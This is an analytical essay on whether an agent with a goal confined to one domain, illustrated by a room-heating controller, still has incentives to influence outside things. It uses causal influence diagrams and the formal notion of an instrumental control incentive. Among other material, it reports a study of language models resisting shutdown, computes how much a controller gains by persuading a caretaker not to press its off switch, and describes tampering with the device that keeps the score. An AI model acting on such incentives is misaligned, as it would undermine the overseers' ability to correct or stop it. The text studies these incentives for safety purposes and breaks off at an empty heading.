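# When a goal confined to a bounded domain still gives an agent reasons to control what lies outside it

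## Causal diagrams and goals confined to a domain

AI safety researchers have long hoped that an agent whose goal concerns only a small part of the world, such as one room, one simulation or one task, would have no reason to resist correction or gather power anywhere else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach "domesticity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A commentary on the book, *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), quotes his proposal to motivate a system to confine itself to "acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". The standard example there is an oracle, a machine that works inside a closed environment and whose only goal is to answer questions correctly. *Task AGI*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum (a site for technical work on AI safety), bases a similar hope on the limits of tasks. An agent can finish a limited task within a limited region of space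 and time, so its designers could in principle limit its power to what the task requires.

*Superintelligence 14*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes domesticity as making an AI "only care about a small part of the world" and also not want to interfere with the rest for the sake of that part. It is not obvious that the second condition follows from the first. One member of the group found it odd that Bostrom considered domesticity easier than specifying human values. Bostrom had argued earlier in the book that even a goal as modest as making exactly ten paperclips could lead an AI to cover the universe in computing hardware.

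Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lays out the familiar argument that agents with wide goals can be expected to resist shutdown. Staying in operation raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so agents with such goals will probably pursue self-preservation, which includes avoiding shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell's shorter version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Thorstad thinks the argument is incomplete because an agent may have several goals, and one of them, such as respect for human preferences, may count against self-preservation. Any prediction about the agent's behaviour therefore needs assumptions about all its goals and how much weight each has.

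Thorstad restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it is indifferent to tampering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. This condition doesn't depend on how much of the world the preference covers, so an agent that merely prefers one warm room to one cold room can meet it.

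There is also a little experimental evidence on narrow tasks. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. But researchers at DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of the result, and Thorstad cautions against concluding much from one study of one task.

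A controller that heats a single room is an example simple enough to draw as a causal diagram. Its utility is 1 if the room is warm and 0 otherwise. The goal's domain includes the room and its heater, but not the power supply or the building manager, who may cut the power. The controller sets the heater and can also send messages to the manager.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem in which every arrow stands for direct causal influence. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) combined influence diagrams, which decision analysts use to lay out choices and payoffs, with causal graphs, which show what affects what. The diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A utility node is a quantity the agent maximises (if there are several,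 it maximises their sum). All other variables are called "chance nodes" in the 2019 paper and "structure nodes" in later papers. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) also calls decision nodes "action nodes". These differences in naming don't change the mathematics.

The room example has one decision *D*, which covers both the heater setting and any message to the manager, and one utility *U*. Its other variables are the manager's action *M*, the power supply *P*, the heater's output *H* and the room's temperature *R*. Six arrows connect them. The controller's setting affects the heater (*D* → *H*) and its messages may affect the manager (*D* → *M*). The manager can cut the power (*M* → *P*), the heater needs power (*P* → *H*), the heater warms the room (*H* → *R*), and the room's temperature fixes the score (*R* → *U*). Followed forwards from the decision, the arrows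 make two chains:

*D* → *H* → *R* → *U*

*D* → *M* → *P* → *H* → *R* → *U*

A chain like this, in which each arrow starts where the previous one ended, is called a directed path. If a directed path leads from one variable to another, the first is an ancestor of the second, and the second is its descendant. If the path is a single arrow, they are called parent and child. For example, *H* has two parents, *D* and *P*, while *M* is an ancestor of *R* but not its parent. The graph has no cycles, meaning that no variable is its own ancestor. To represent real feedback, as between a heater and a thermostat that keeps checking it, the modeller has to draw a separate node for each moment.

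The diagram has no arrow from *M* to *R*, so the manager can affect the room only through the power. It also has no arrow from *P* to *U*, so the controller values electricity only for its effect on the heater.

So far this is only structure. To turn the graph into a model, one adds for each variable other than the decision a probability distribution given its parents. For any option *d* the probability of a full outcome is then a product with one factor per variable:

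Pr(*m*, *p*, *h*, *r*, *u* | *d*) = Pr(*m* | *d*) · Pr(*p* | *m*) · Pr(*h* | *d*, *p*) · Pr(*r* | *h*) · Pr(*u* | *r*)

The decision has no factor of its own because the agent supplies it. A policy is a rule for choosing *D* given what the agent knows at the time, and an optimal policy has the highest expected utility. Since *U* is either 1 or 0, the controller's expected utility is the probability that the room is warm, so the controller picks the option for which that probability is highest.

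Observing a variable is not the same as intervening on it. Suppose a visitor finds the heater cold. Either the controller left it off or the power is out, so the cold heater is some evidence of a power cut. If the visitor had pulled out the heater's plug herself, the heater would be just as cold but would carry no news about the supply. The second case is an intervention, for which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(*H* = off). It replaces whatever normally determines *H* with a constant, which removes the influence of everything that points into *H* and leaves the rest of the model alone. In symbols,

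Pr(*P* = off | *H* = off) > Pr(*P* = off), but Pr(*P* = off | do(*H* = off)) = Pr(*P* = off).

Intervening on a variable can change its descendants but not its ancestors. Observing the variable changes nothing, but it may provide information about both.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) counts a variable as observed exactly when it is a parent of the decision, so the arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to maximise a user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the system cannot measure activity. It has only a step count from a fitness tracker, so an arrow runs to the recommendation from the step count but not from activity. In the room example as drawn, no arrow enters *D*. A thermometer reading taken before the decision would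 be another node with an arrow into *D*. The manager's response to a message could not be such a node, because it comes after the decision and the arrow would create a cycle.

A diagram of this kind shows where influence may run but not how strong it is. Everitt and colleagues regard this as both a strength and a weakness. A reader can draw conclusions about an agent's incentives without knowing the numbers, but cannot compare the sizes of two incentives and must still know which arrows exist.

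### Local goals

With this vocabulary the idea of caring about only part of the world becomes fairly exact. Set the decision and the utility aside. A domain is a chosen set of the remaining variables, the inside variables, and every variable not in the set is outside. A goal is local to a domain if each direct cause of the utility is either an inside variable or the decision itself. Writing *I* for the domain and Pa(*U*) for the parents of the utility, the condition is

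Pa(*U*) ⊆ *I* ∪ {*D*}.

For the room, *I* contains *H* and *R*, and the only parent of *U* is *R*, so the controller's goal is local. It would stay local if the designers subtracted a small amount from the utility for every message the controller sent, since that adds only an arrow from *D* to *U*, but not if they subtracted the building's electricity bill, because the utility would then depend directly on something outside the room.

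The analyst chooses the domain. Shrinking it to *R* alone would put the heater outside the domain, but the goal would still be local. Which variables count as direct causes also depends on how detailed the diagram is. If the modeller left out the heater and the room, an arrow would run directly from the power supply to the utility, and the goal would no longer count as local even though nothing in the building had changed. The definition is useful only when the diagram includes the things the goal is about.

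It also constrains only the utility's parents, not its other ancestors. In the room example, the goal is still local even though *M* and *P* are ancestors of *U*, two or more arrows back.

### Locality as a distance

Adam Shimi's *Locality of goals* (2020) makes the idea precise in a different way, by measuring how far from the system one must look to check whether it has achieved its goal. A goal's locality is inversely proportional to the radius of the smallest ball around the system whose contents are enough to settle the question. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is about as local as a goal can be. Keeping the room at 23 °C is less local, because checking it requires looking at the room, and a world without deaths from cancer is less local still, because checking it requires searching the whole planet. If the model of the world includes time, the ball also extends into the past and future,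 so a robot that maximises its twitching over the next second has a more local goal than one that maximises it for ever.

The thermostat in these examples comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the same device, wired to a water tank or a train, would regulate the water level or the speed just as well. On this view, a simple thermostat's goal concerns the state of its sensor, not heat or any particular room. As it gains a camera, a position signal and the ability to reason about what its inputs mean, it suits fewer and fewer other settings, until it becomes natural to say its goal is about this particular room. Shimi considers the simple and enriched thermostats to differ in locality.

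Shimi did not claim that more locality is always safer. A system whose goal concerns only its own input may tamper with its sensor, which researchers call wireheading. A system whose goal concerns the outside world may instead pursue the instrumental aims that Bostrom and others warned about. Shimi described his account as a first exploration, some way short of a formalisation.

A comment beneath the post raised several difficulties. One was that the subject of a goal can move. Keeping a room above 23 degrees is not a very local goal if someone moves the room across the continent, or cuts it into four pieces and sends each to a separate galaxy. How far one must look to check a goal therefore depends on what happens, and in the worst case that distance often has no limit. The commenter expected the measure to be near zero for almost any goal about the environment and near one for goals about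 the system's own inputs, outputs and internal state.

Defining locality by a set of variables avoids part of this problem. The room's temperature is the same variable wherever the room is, and a set can include a single distant vase without including the whole galaxy between, a distinction the commenter complained a single radius cannot make. But moving the room would change what affects it, and a causal diagram of the room describes it only where it now stands. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in such diagrams.

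The second difficulty goes deeper, I think it is fair to say, than anything about geometry.

Suppose an observer could confirm a system's success by reading a memory cell 30 centimetres from it, but the system has to check another cell 200 miles away. The commenter argued that 200 miles is the relevant figure, because that is how far the system's behaviour has to exert influence. For safety, the distance that matters is the one over which the system acts. The controller's success is visible within a few metres, but its messages reach the manager's office, however far away that is.

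The commenter also asked how sure the system has to be. An agent that wants to be completely certain it has eaten an ice cream could search everything within reach and still not rule out a clever deception. *Task goal*, another Alignment Forum entry, gives the example of the enchanted broomstick in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which is told to fill a cauldron. Even if an overfull cauldron scores no better than a full one, the broomstick never assigns probability 1 to the cauldron's being full, since its cameras or memory may be faulty. One more bucket always raises the probability slightly, so the broomstick keeps pouring and the workshop floods. The entry proposes a threshold, so that the broomstick carries out some plan with at least a 95% probability of filling the cauldron at least 90% full, then stops. This limits how much effort an agent makes but not where it directs that effort. If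 the manager is likely enough to cut the power, a room controller with a 95% threshold may be unable to reach it without sending a message.

Finally, the commenter doubted that goals about the environment exist, because a system can only check its inputs, outputs and internal state. This doubt has a mathematical counterpart. A second controller could have a utility that depends only on its decision, with the score for each option *d* set to the probability that *d* leads to a warm room in this building. It would rank every option as the first controller does, including sending messages to the manager. Their rankings would differ only if the building changed and the second controller's scores did not. Behaviour in one fixed setting therefore cannot show whether a goal is local, and drawing the arrows into *U* requires knowing how the designers built the system.

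If the manager never received the controller's messages, the diagram would have no arrow from *D* to *M*. The room, the heater and the utility would be the same, and the goal would still be local, but the controller could no longer make its room warmer by changing what the manager does. What must be true of a domain, besides containing the direct causes of the utility, for an agent to have no reason to control anything outside it?

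## How a local goal can give a reason to control outside variables

The room controller has a reason to influence the building manager if doing so raises its expected utility. Suppose it has two options. Under decision 0, it runs the heater and sends nothing, and the power stays on with probability 0.8. Under decision 1, it runs the heater and also writes to the manager, who then becomes less likely to cut the power, so the probability rises to 0.99. If the heater always warms the room when it has power, the controller's expected utility is 0.80 under decision 0 and 0.99 under decision 1, so it writes to the manager.

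The gain of 0.19 comes from the message, because the two decisions differ only in that. But many decisions affect the utility along several paths, and comparing the totals doesn't show how much of the effect went through any one variable.

### The instrumental control incentive

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed a definition that isolates the part of a decision's effect on utility that passes through a single variable. It compares the utility of an optimal decision with the utility the agent would get if that variable took the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything else still responded to the agent's actual decision.

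*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects students' test results directly, and also indirectly by changing how many attend. To isolate the indirect effect, we can suppose that the lecture is not online but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture were online. No real class could be in this state, but we can still use a model to calculate its test results. Such a quantity is called a nested counterfactual, because it puts the answer to one "what if" question inside another.

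Comparing two decisions in the same world requires slightly more than the probabilities of the previous section. Everitt and colleagues therefore use a structural causal influence model, in which every variable except the decision is a fixed function of its parents and its own random term. The random terms are independent of each other and are the only source of chance in the model. Once their values are fixed, each decision leads to exactly one outcome.

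In the room, the manager's random term might be their mood on a given day. Out of a hundred equally likely days, the manager would leave the power on with or without a message on eighty, leave it on only after a message on nineteen, and cut it regardless on one. This is the simplest split that fits the two probabilities.

Write *X*(*d*) for the value that *X* would take under decision *d*, and *U*(π, *X*(*d*)) for the utility when the agent follows policy π but *X* takes that value. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X*, in a context *c* (what it observes before choosing), if for every optimal policy π

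E[*U*(π, *X*(*d*)) | *c*] ≠ E[*U*(π) | *c*].

Carey and colleagues specify that, for each optimal policy, the two sides must differ for at least one context *c* with positive probability and at least one alternative decision *d*. The room controller observes nothing, so it has only one context.

Its optimal choice is decision 1. If the power behaves as it would have under decision 0, it is on for eighty of the hundred days. The heater's switch is on throughout, so the room is warm on exactly those eighty days, and

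E[*U*(1)] − E[*U*(1, *P*(0))] = 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19.

Influence over the power is worth 0.19 to the controller, even though the power does not appear in its utility. The same calculation gives 0.19 for the manager's action, the heater's output and the room's temperature, because on the nineteen decisive days the controller's influence passes through each of them in turn. Adding these figures would make no sense, since they all count the same days.

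The definition uses "≠" rather than "<", so it counts any influence through a variable that changes the agent's utility, for better or worse. Suppose running the heater overloads the wiring and sometimes trips the supply. The controller would do better if the power behaved as it does when the heater is off, but it runs the heater anyway because it has no other source of warmth. Its decision affects its utility through the power, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the power. The word "control" is a little misleading here, because the controller would prefer not to have this influence.

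### The path criterion

The graph alone is enough to determine where such incentives are possible. Everitt and colleagues show in Theorem 18 that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through *X*. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it.

An agent has no incentive to control *X* unless a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision has no path to *X* or *X* has no path to the utility. If the decision has no path to *X*, then *X*(*d*) is the value *X* would have had anyway, so substituting it changes nothing. If *X* has no path to the utility, then changing *X* may alter other things but not the utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, whatever functions and probabilities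 the model contains.

For the other direction, we only need to build one model that has the incentive. Take a path from the decision through *X* to the utility. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set every other variable to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Now set *X* to the value it would have had under decision 0, which is 0. Every later variable on the path copies that value, so the utility falls to 0.

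The restriction to one decision does not rule out agents that act many times, because such an agent can choose its whole policy at the outset, and that choice counts as a single decision.

### What follows for a local goal

Theorem 18 has a corollary for local goals, which Everitt and colleagues did not publish. Suppose a goal is local to a domain and *X* is a variable outside it. If the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on *X*, then some directed path leads from the decision out to *X*, back into the domain, and then to the utility.

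To see why, consider a path from the decision through *X* to the utility. The last variable before the utility is a direct cause of it, so by the definition of a local goal that variable is either an inside variable or the decision itself. It cannot be the decision, because the path starts there and the graph has no cycles. It is therefore an inside variable, so the path must cross from outside to inside somewhere after *X*. Conversely, if such a path exists, the diagram admits an incentive on every outside variable along it.

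An agent with a local goal can have an incentive to control an outside variable only if that variable affects something inside the domain. By contrast, an agent whose utility included the building's electricity bill could have an incentive to control the bill even if the bill had no effect on the room. In the room example, the path returns to the room through the arrow from the power supply to the heater. Without that arrow, or the arrow from the decision to the manager, the agent could not have an incentive to control either the manager's action or the power supply.

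*MONA* (2025) uses Theorem 18 to prove a similar result about time. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a method for training reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards. When an ordinary reinforcement learning agent takes an action, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from then on. A MONA agent has one only on the current step's state and rewards, including an approval score. If we treat the current step as the domain, everything later is outside it. The agent's action still affects the future, but no path can lead from the future back to the current step, because later events do not cause earlier ones. A room lacks this protection because events in the manager's office today can affect the heater tonight.

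### Value of control, responses and side effects

An agent might benefit from control over a variable that it has no way to affect. Add the weather to the diagram, with an arrow into the room's temperature. The controller would gain if it could make the evening mild, but its decision has no path to the weather. Decision analysts say that the weather has positive value of control. In symbols, *X* has positive value of control if

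max over π of E[*U*] < max over π and *g* of E[*U* with *X* following *g*],

where *g* is any rule the agent might choose for how *X* responds to its own causes. The graphical test requires only a directed path from *X* to the utility, after deleting arrows from observations that an optimal policy can ignore.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined an incentive to intervene as value of control. Carey and colleagues objected that this definition overstates the incentives that shape behaviour. Under it, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

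The two measures can also differ when the agent does have influence, because value of control measures what the agent could still gain from more influence, while the instrumental control incentive measures what depends on the influence it already has. If the controller could set the power directly, its expected utility would rise from 0.99 to 1, so the power's value of control is only 0.01, compared with an instrumental control incentive of 0.19. If the manager always obeyed messages, the value of control would fall to zero and the incentive would rise to 0.20.

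Value of control is still useful as a warning, because a diagram only approximates reality. Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make it run arbitrary code, a possibility that a designer's diagram of the game would be very unlikely to include. If an agent finds an influence that its designers left out, a variable with value of control may also have an instrumental control incentive. This isn't a concern for a heater and the weather, but it would be for a manager whom the designers wrongly believed to ignore all messages.

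The same paper gives an example of a design that separates the desire to influence something from the ability to do so. A question-answering system earns reward for correct answers. If asked whether a company will go bankrupt within a week, it may cause the bankruptcy by predicting it, because investors read the prediction and lose confidence. The state of the world then lies on a path from the answer to the reward. Stuart Armstrong's proposed counterfactual oracle tosses a biased coin for each question to decide whether people will read the answer. If they do, the reward is zero whatever happens. Otherwise, a machine compares the unread answer with what happened. When nobody reads the answer, the state of the world still has value of control, since the system would score better if events matched its answer, but the answer has no path to those events. When people do read it, the answer can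 change events but events can't change the reward, so neither case leaves an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world.

A response incentive runs in the opposite direction, from the world to the decision. Everitt and colleagues say there is a response incentive on a variable when every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change in the variable would change the decision. Suppose the manager posts a notice of tonight's power cut. The controller responds to the planned cut if it reads the notice and heats the room early, but controls whether the cut happens if it persuades the manager to call it off. Designers may well want an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that it stops when someone presses it, but they would be far less happy for it to have an instrumental control incentive on whether someone presses the button.

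Finally, an agent can change a variable without gaining anything from the change. Every optimal policy runs the heater, which raises the electricity bill. But no path leads from the bill to the controller's utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the bill. The higher bill is a side effect, and Everitt and colleagues note that their definition leaves side effects out. Without such an incentive, the agent has no reason to steer a variable in either direction, but it may still change it a great deal.

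### Rewriting a distant goal as a local one

The previous section described a second controller that scores each option by how likely it is to lead to a warm room. The same construction works for any goal. Divide the variables into the agent's observations *o*, its actions *a* and everything else, and let the utility *u* depend on things far away that the agent never observes. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest E[*u* | *o*, do(*a*)]. To compute this, it has to average over the unobserved variables anyway. One can do the averaging in advance and store the result as a new utility:

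*u*′(*o*, *a*) = E[*u* | *o*, do(*a*)].

An agent that maximises *u*′ makes the same choices as one that maximises *u*, although *u*′ depends only on the agent's own observations and actions. If the agent acts over several rounds, *u*′ depends on the whole record of these, and the agent averages *u*′ over the ways the record could continue.

In the room example, *u*′ is 0.80 for decision 0 and 0.99 for decision 1. Its only direct cause is the decision, so this goal is local to every domain, even an empty one. The only path to the utility is the arrow from the decision, so by Theorem 18 there is no instrumental control incentive on anything outside the domain. But the controller still writes to the manager, and its influence on the power now formally counts as a side effect.

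The variables listed in a utility function are therefore a poor guide to how far an agent's behaviour reaches. The 0.19 gap between the two scores reflects a fact about the manager, which whoever wrote the scores built into them. The single-arrow diagram is correct only if the scores would stay the same when the building changed. If something recalculates them, the controller is still pursuing a warm room, with the goal written differently, and the diagram should include the manager and the power.

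Behaviour can be ambiguous even without any rewriting. Suppose the heater is permanently on, so the controller decides only whether to write to the manager. Every path from its decision to its utility then runs through the power. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a graded measure of how goal-directed a system is towards a given variable. It proves that if a variable blocks all paths from the decision to the utility, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the utility itself. The paper calls this kind of instrumental goal a "pseudo-terminal goal", because a rational agent wants the variable to take the same value whatever the circumstances, as it would if it valued the variable for its own sake. So an observer of this controller could not tell whether it wanted a warm room or simply wanted the power to stay on, even though the power is outside its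 domain.

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, gives a more general account of how a variable can matter to an agent that doesn't value it for its own sake. In his account, probability flows from causes to effects, and value flows back from effects to causes. A headache pill is worth more to someone with a headache, but only if they believe it works. Similarly, power is valuable to the controller because it runs the heater, and the heater is valuable because it warms the room. This is a proposal about how an agent's values ought to fit its causal beliefs, and it requires a graph that includes every shared effect of any two variables. In Vassend's example, orange juice and a medicine seem unrelated until one learns that together they cause a nasty side effect. An outside variable may likewise seem irrelevant to a local goal until someone adds a missing effect to the graph.

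### What a path leaves open

One might object that showing a diagram admits an incentive is much weaker than showing that an actual agent has one. The completeness proof uses a contrived model in which every variable copies the last, and a real building could have the path without the incentive. Suppose a backup generator starts whenever the supply fails. It provides less current, so the heater's output falls, but the room stays warm enough to meet the manager's goal. The manager's decision still affects the power, the power affects the heater and the heater affects the temperature. But both decisions now give a utility of 1, so the manager gains nothing by influencing the power.

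This is correct, and it means that the criterion can give false alarms. If the diagram is right, the criterion can't miss an incentive, because no choice of functions or probabilities creates one without a path. No test based on the graph alone could do better, since for any path there is some model with the incentive. A designer can therefore rule out the incentive by removing the path, without knowing the functions or probabilities. If the path has to stay, the designer needs to know a good deal about the building to tell whether the incentive is there.

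The graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is either. If the generator starts in only half of all power cuts, the expected utility is 0.90 under decision 0 and 0.995 under decision 1. The incentive on the power is now 0.095, half what it was without a generator, though the arrows in the diagram are the same. I suspect this is the more serious limitation in a densely connected world, where the graph would show incentives on almost everything but not which are strongest.

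Even a strong incentive doesn't determine what the agent will do. Suppose the designers subtract 0.30 from the utility for each message, which keeps the goal local. Sending a message (decision 1) is now worth only 0.69, so the controller sends none and gets 0.80. It still has an instrumental control incentive on the power under Carey and colleagues' definition, because its expected utility would be 0.99 if the power behaved as it would after a message but the controller sent none. The controller doesn't act on this incentive because the 0.30 penalty for a message is larger than the 0.19 it would gain from influencing the power.

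### Intention as a refinement

A narrower concept would include only the outcomes that were an agent's reasons for choosing its action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in roughly this way. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway. So Bob intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows he will do both.

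The full definition covers actions taken for several reasons. Someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, when no single benefit would have been enough. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that would together make the alternative just as good. The set must be minimal to exclude side effects that were not reasons for giving, such as receiving the charity's newsletter. Under the definition, an outcome also counts as intended only in those settings of the random variables where causing it was part of the agent's reason for acting.

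In the original room example, if decision 0 were guaranteed the same power that decision 1 would have secured, it would also score 0.99. The controller therefore intends to keep the power on, but only on the nineteen days when its message prevents the power from going off. On the other eighty, the power would have stayed on anyway. If each message lowers the score by 0.30, the controller sends none and has no intention regarding the power, although the instrumental control incentive remains.

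Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive: a path from the decision through the outcome to the utility. The corollary about local goals therefore also applies to intention, so an agent with a local goal can intend to change something outside its domain only if the change can affect something inside. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because each is a step towards the coffee.

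This depends on how intention is defined, and there is no agreed definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a formal definition as an open problem and notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt "the road to hell". Ward and colleagues' definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, which requires that the agent want the outcome. Indirect intent also covers the nearly certain side effects of what the agent wants, including the destruction of Alice's car. On that broader definition, an agent with a local goal could intend changes outside its domain that never affect anything inside it, and the corollary would fail. Logicians have mostly worried that their systems attribute too many intentions rather than too few. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that even a recent theory designed to avoid this makes agents intend side effects they merely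 foresee, and develops a logic that draws finer distinctions.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. A controller that doesn't know the manager can cut the power cannot intend to prevent it, even if the designers' diagram shows that the manager can. Since an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, in which one guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. For example, one could connect the heater to a power supply that never fails and check whether the controller stops sending messages.

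They applied this test to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it the goal of making a user say "banana" and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys, then towards bananas once the user had said "monkey". By the behavioural definition, it had intended the intermediate step of getting the user to say "monkey".

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, this would mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against being harmless. The test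 works only if guaranteeing the outcome changes nothing else that matters to the agent.

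## Routes that leave the domain and come back

An outside route is a directed path from an agent's decision to its utility that passes through at least one outside variable and, if the goal is local, then returns to the domain. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* discusses the problem these routes pose for anything designers would prefer an agent to leave alone, such as people's political beliefs. Leaving such a thing out of the reward function is not enough, because the agent may still have an incentive to influence it if it interacts with things the reward function includes.

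### Supplies

The most obvious route runs through supplies, which the domain uses but does not produce. The heated room uses electricity, and the controller can influence that supply by writing to the manager. Fuel, spare parts and outside computing power are also supplies.

A route can also pass through other users of a shared supply. Suppose the heater next door is on the same circuit as this one, and the circuit cannot run both at full strength. The controller then gains by persuading the neighbour to turn the other heater off, even though its utility does not depend on the neighbour's room.

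### People who act on the domain

People can carry influence back into a domain without supplying anything. A tenant who finds the room stuffy may open the window, so the controller gains by convincing her that the air is fine:

*D* → tenant's opinion → window → *R* → *U*

The person need not intend to help or hinder the agent. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that chooses posts for a user and tries to maximize clicks. If the domain contains only the posts and the clicks, the user's opinions are outside it, but the posts affect those opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. A more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may get more clicks by choosing posts that stir up strong emotions.

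A program trading for profit on one account has a similar route through other traders. Its orders can move the market price, which changes the value of the account. *Path-Specific Objectives* uses market prices as an example of something a designer may legally have to keep an agent from steering, since deliberately influencing a price may be market manipulation.

### The off switch

An off switch does not heat the room, but it affects whether the controller's later actions happen. Let *B* stand for whether the caretaker presses the switch, *D*₁ for what the controller does now and *D*₂ for what it does in an hour:

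*D*₁ → *B* → *D*₂ → *H* → *R* → *U*

This chain passes through a second decision, but Theorem 18 covers only diagrams with one. The previous section handled this by letting the agent choose its whole policy at the outset. To see what the agent gains from one particular action, it is more useful to treat that action as the only decision and fix the policy for all later steps. *Path-Specific Objectives* uses the policy that the agent currently expects its future self to follow.

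An arrow into a decision normally shows only what the agent knows when it chooses. Once the policy for *D*₂ is fixed, that information determines what the agent does, so *D*₂ is an ordinary variable that depends on its parents, and an arrow into it represents influence like any other arrow.

We can calculate how much this route is worth using the set-up of Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons, which Thorstad describes. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability *g*. The agent can act to lower this probability to *f*, or raise it by trying to press the button itself. Let *u* be the agent's expected utility if nobody presses the button, and *v* its expected utility if somebody does. Lowering the probability from *g* to *f* then raises the agent's expected utility by

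(*g* − *f*)(*u* − *v*).

Suppose the caretaker will press the off switch with probability 0.3, or 0.1 if the controller sends her a reassuring message. The room ends up warm with probability 0.95 if the controller keeps running and 0.45 if it doesn't. Sending the message therefore raises the probability of a warm room by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the room were equally likely to end up warm either way, the message would make no difference, and if it were more likely to end up warm with the controller off, the controller would do better to press the switch itself.

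The formula leaves out any value the agent places on obedience. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which drops something it would rather eat when he asks. A controller that valued obedience might similarly accept the loss of 0.1.

### The agent's own later observations

An outside variable can also affect a domain just by informing the agent. Suppose there will be a power cut tonight with probability 0.2. If the controller heats the room early, the room stays warm through a cut, but if no cut comes it gets too hot and scores 0. Without any news, the controller does best not to heat early, and its expected utility is 0.8. If it first asks the manager to post tonight's schedule, it can heat early only when a cut is coming, and its expected utility rises to 1. With *N* for the notice, the route is

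*D*₁ → *N* → *D*₂ → *H* → *R* → *U*

The request is worth 0.2 to the controller, although it doesn't affect the power supply. The notice affects the room only through what the controller does after reading it. By the same reasoning, an agent with a task in one room could have an incentive to put cameras in the corridor or read the manager's letters.

Some observations are useless for the later choice, and these create no route. Everitt and colleagues call an observation nonrequisite if it carries no further information about the utility once the agent's other observations and its choice are known. In symbols, *X* is nonrequisite for a decision *D* if

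*X* ⊥ *U* | (Pa(*D*) ∪ {*D*}) \ {*X*},

where *U* covers only the utilities that *D* can affect, and ⊥ means that the graph alone guarantees independence. Since an optimal policy can ignore such an observation, we can delete its arrow into the decision.

In one of their hypothetical examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their school and gender. In the example, school affects applicants' preparation but gender does not, so the model can ignore gender. Similarly, the room controller has no use for a photocopy of the manager's notice if it can already read the original.

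Deleting the arrow is safe only if the agent's later policy ignores the observation. Suppose the lobby lights often happened to be red during training when the heater needed to be low, and the controller learned to turn the heater down whenever it saw red lights. Its earlier decisions would then have a route to the heater through the lobby lights, which would not exist for an optimal controller.

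### The device that keeps the score

So far, the controller's utility has depended on the room's actual temperature. In practice, designers often have to score a reading instead. Let *Q* be the reading of a thermometer in the room, and let *C* be a calibration setting on a computer in the basement. If the utility depends on the reading, there is a short route that does not involve the heater at all:

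*D* → *C* → *Q* → *U*

A controller that could change the thermometer's calibration could get maximum utility while the room stayed cold. Its goal would still be local, because the only direct cause of its utility is the thermometer reading inside the room. But if it maximised a number in a file on the basement computer, that file would be a direct cause of its utility, so the goal would not be local to the room.

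Adding a penalty for tampering may not help because, as *Path-Specific Objectives* points out, a reward mechanism that the agent has modified might no longer punish it for the modification. Everitt and colleagues connect this kind of route to Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer. In their terms, the system would have an instrumental control incentive on the function or on the overseer's behaviour.

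### Loops and return delay

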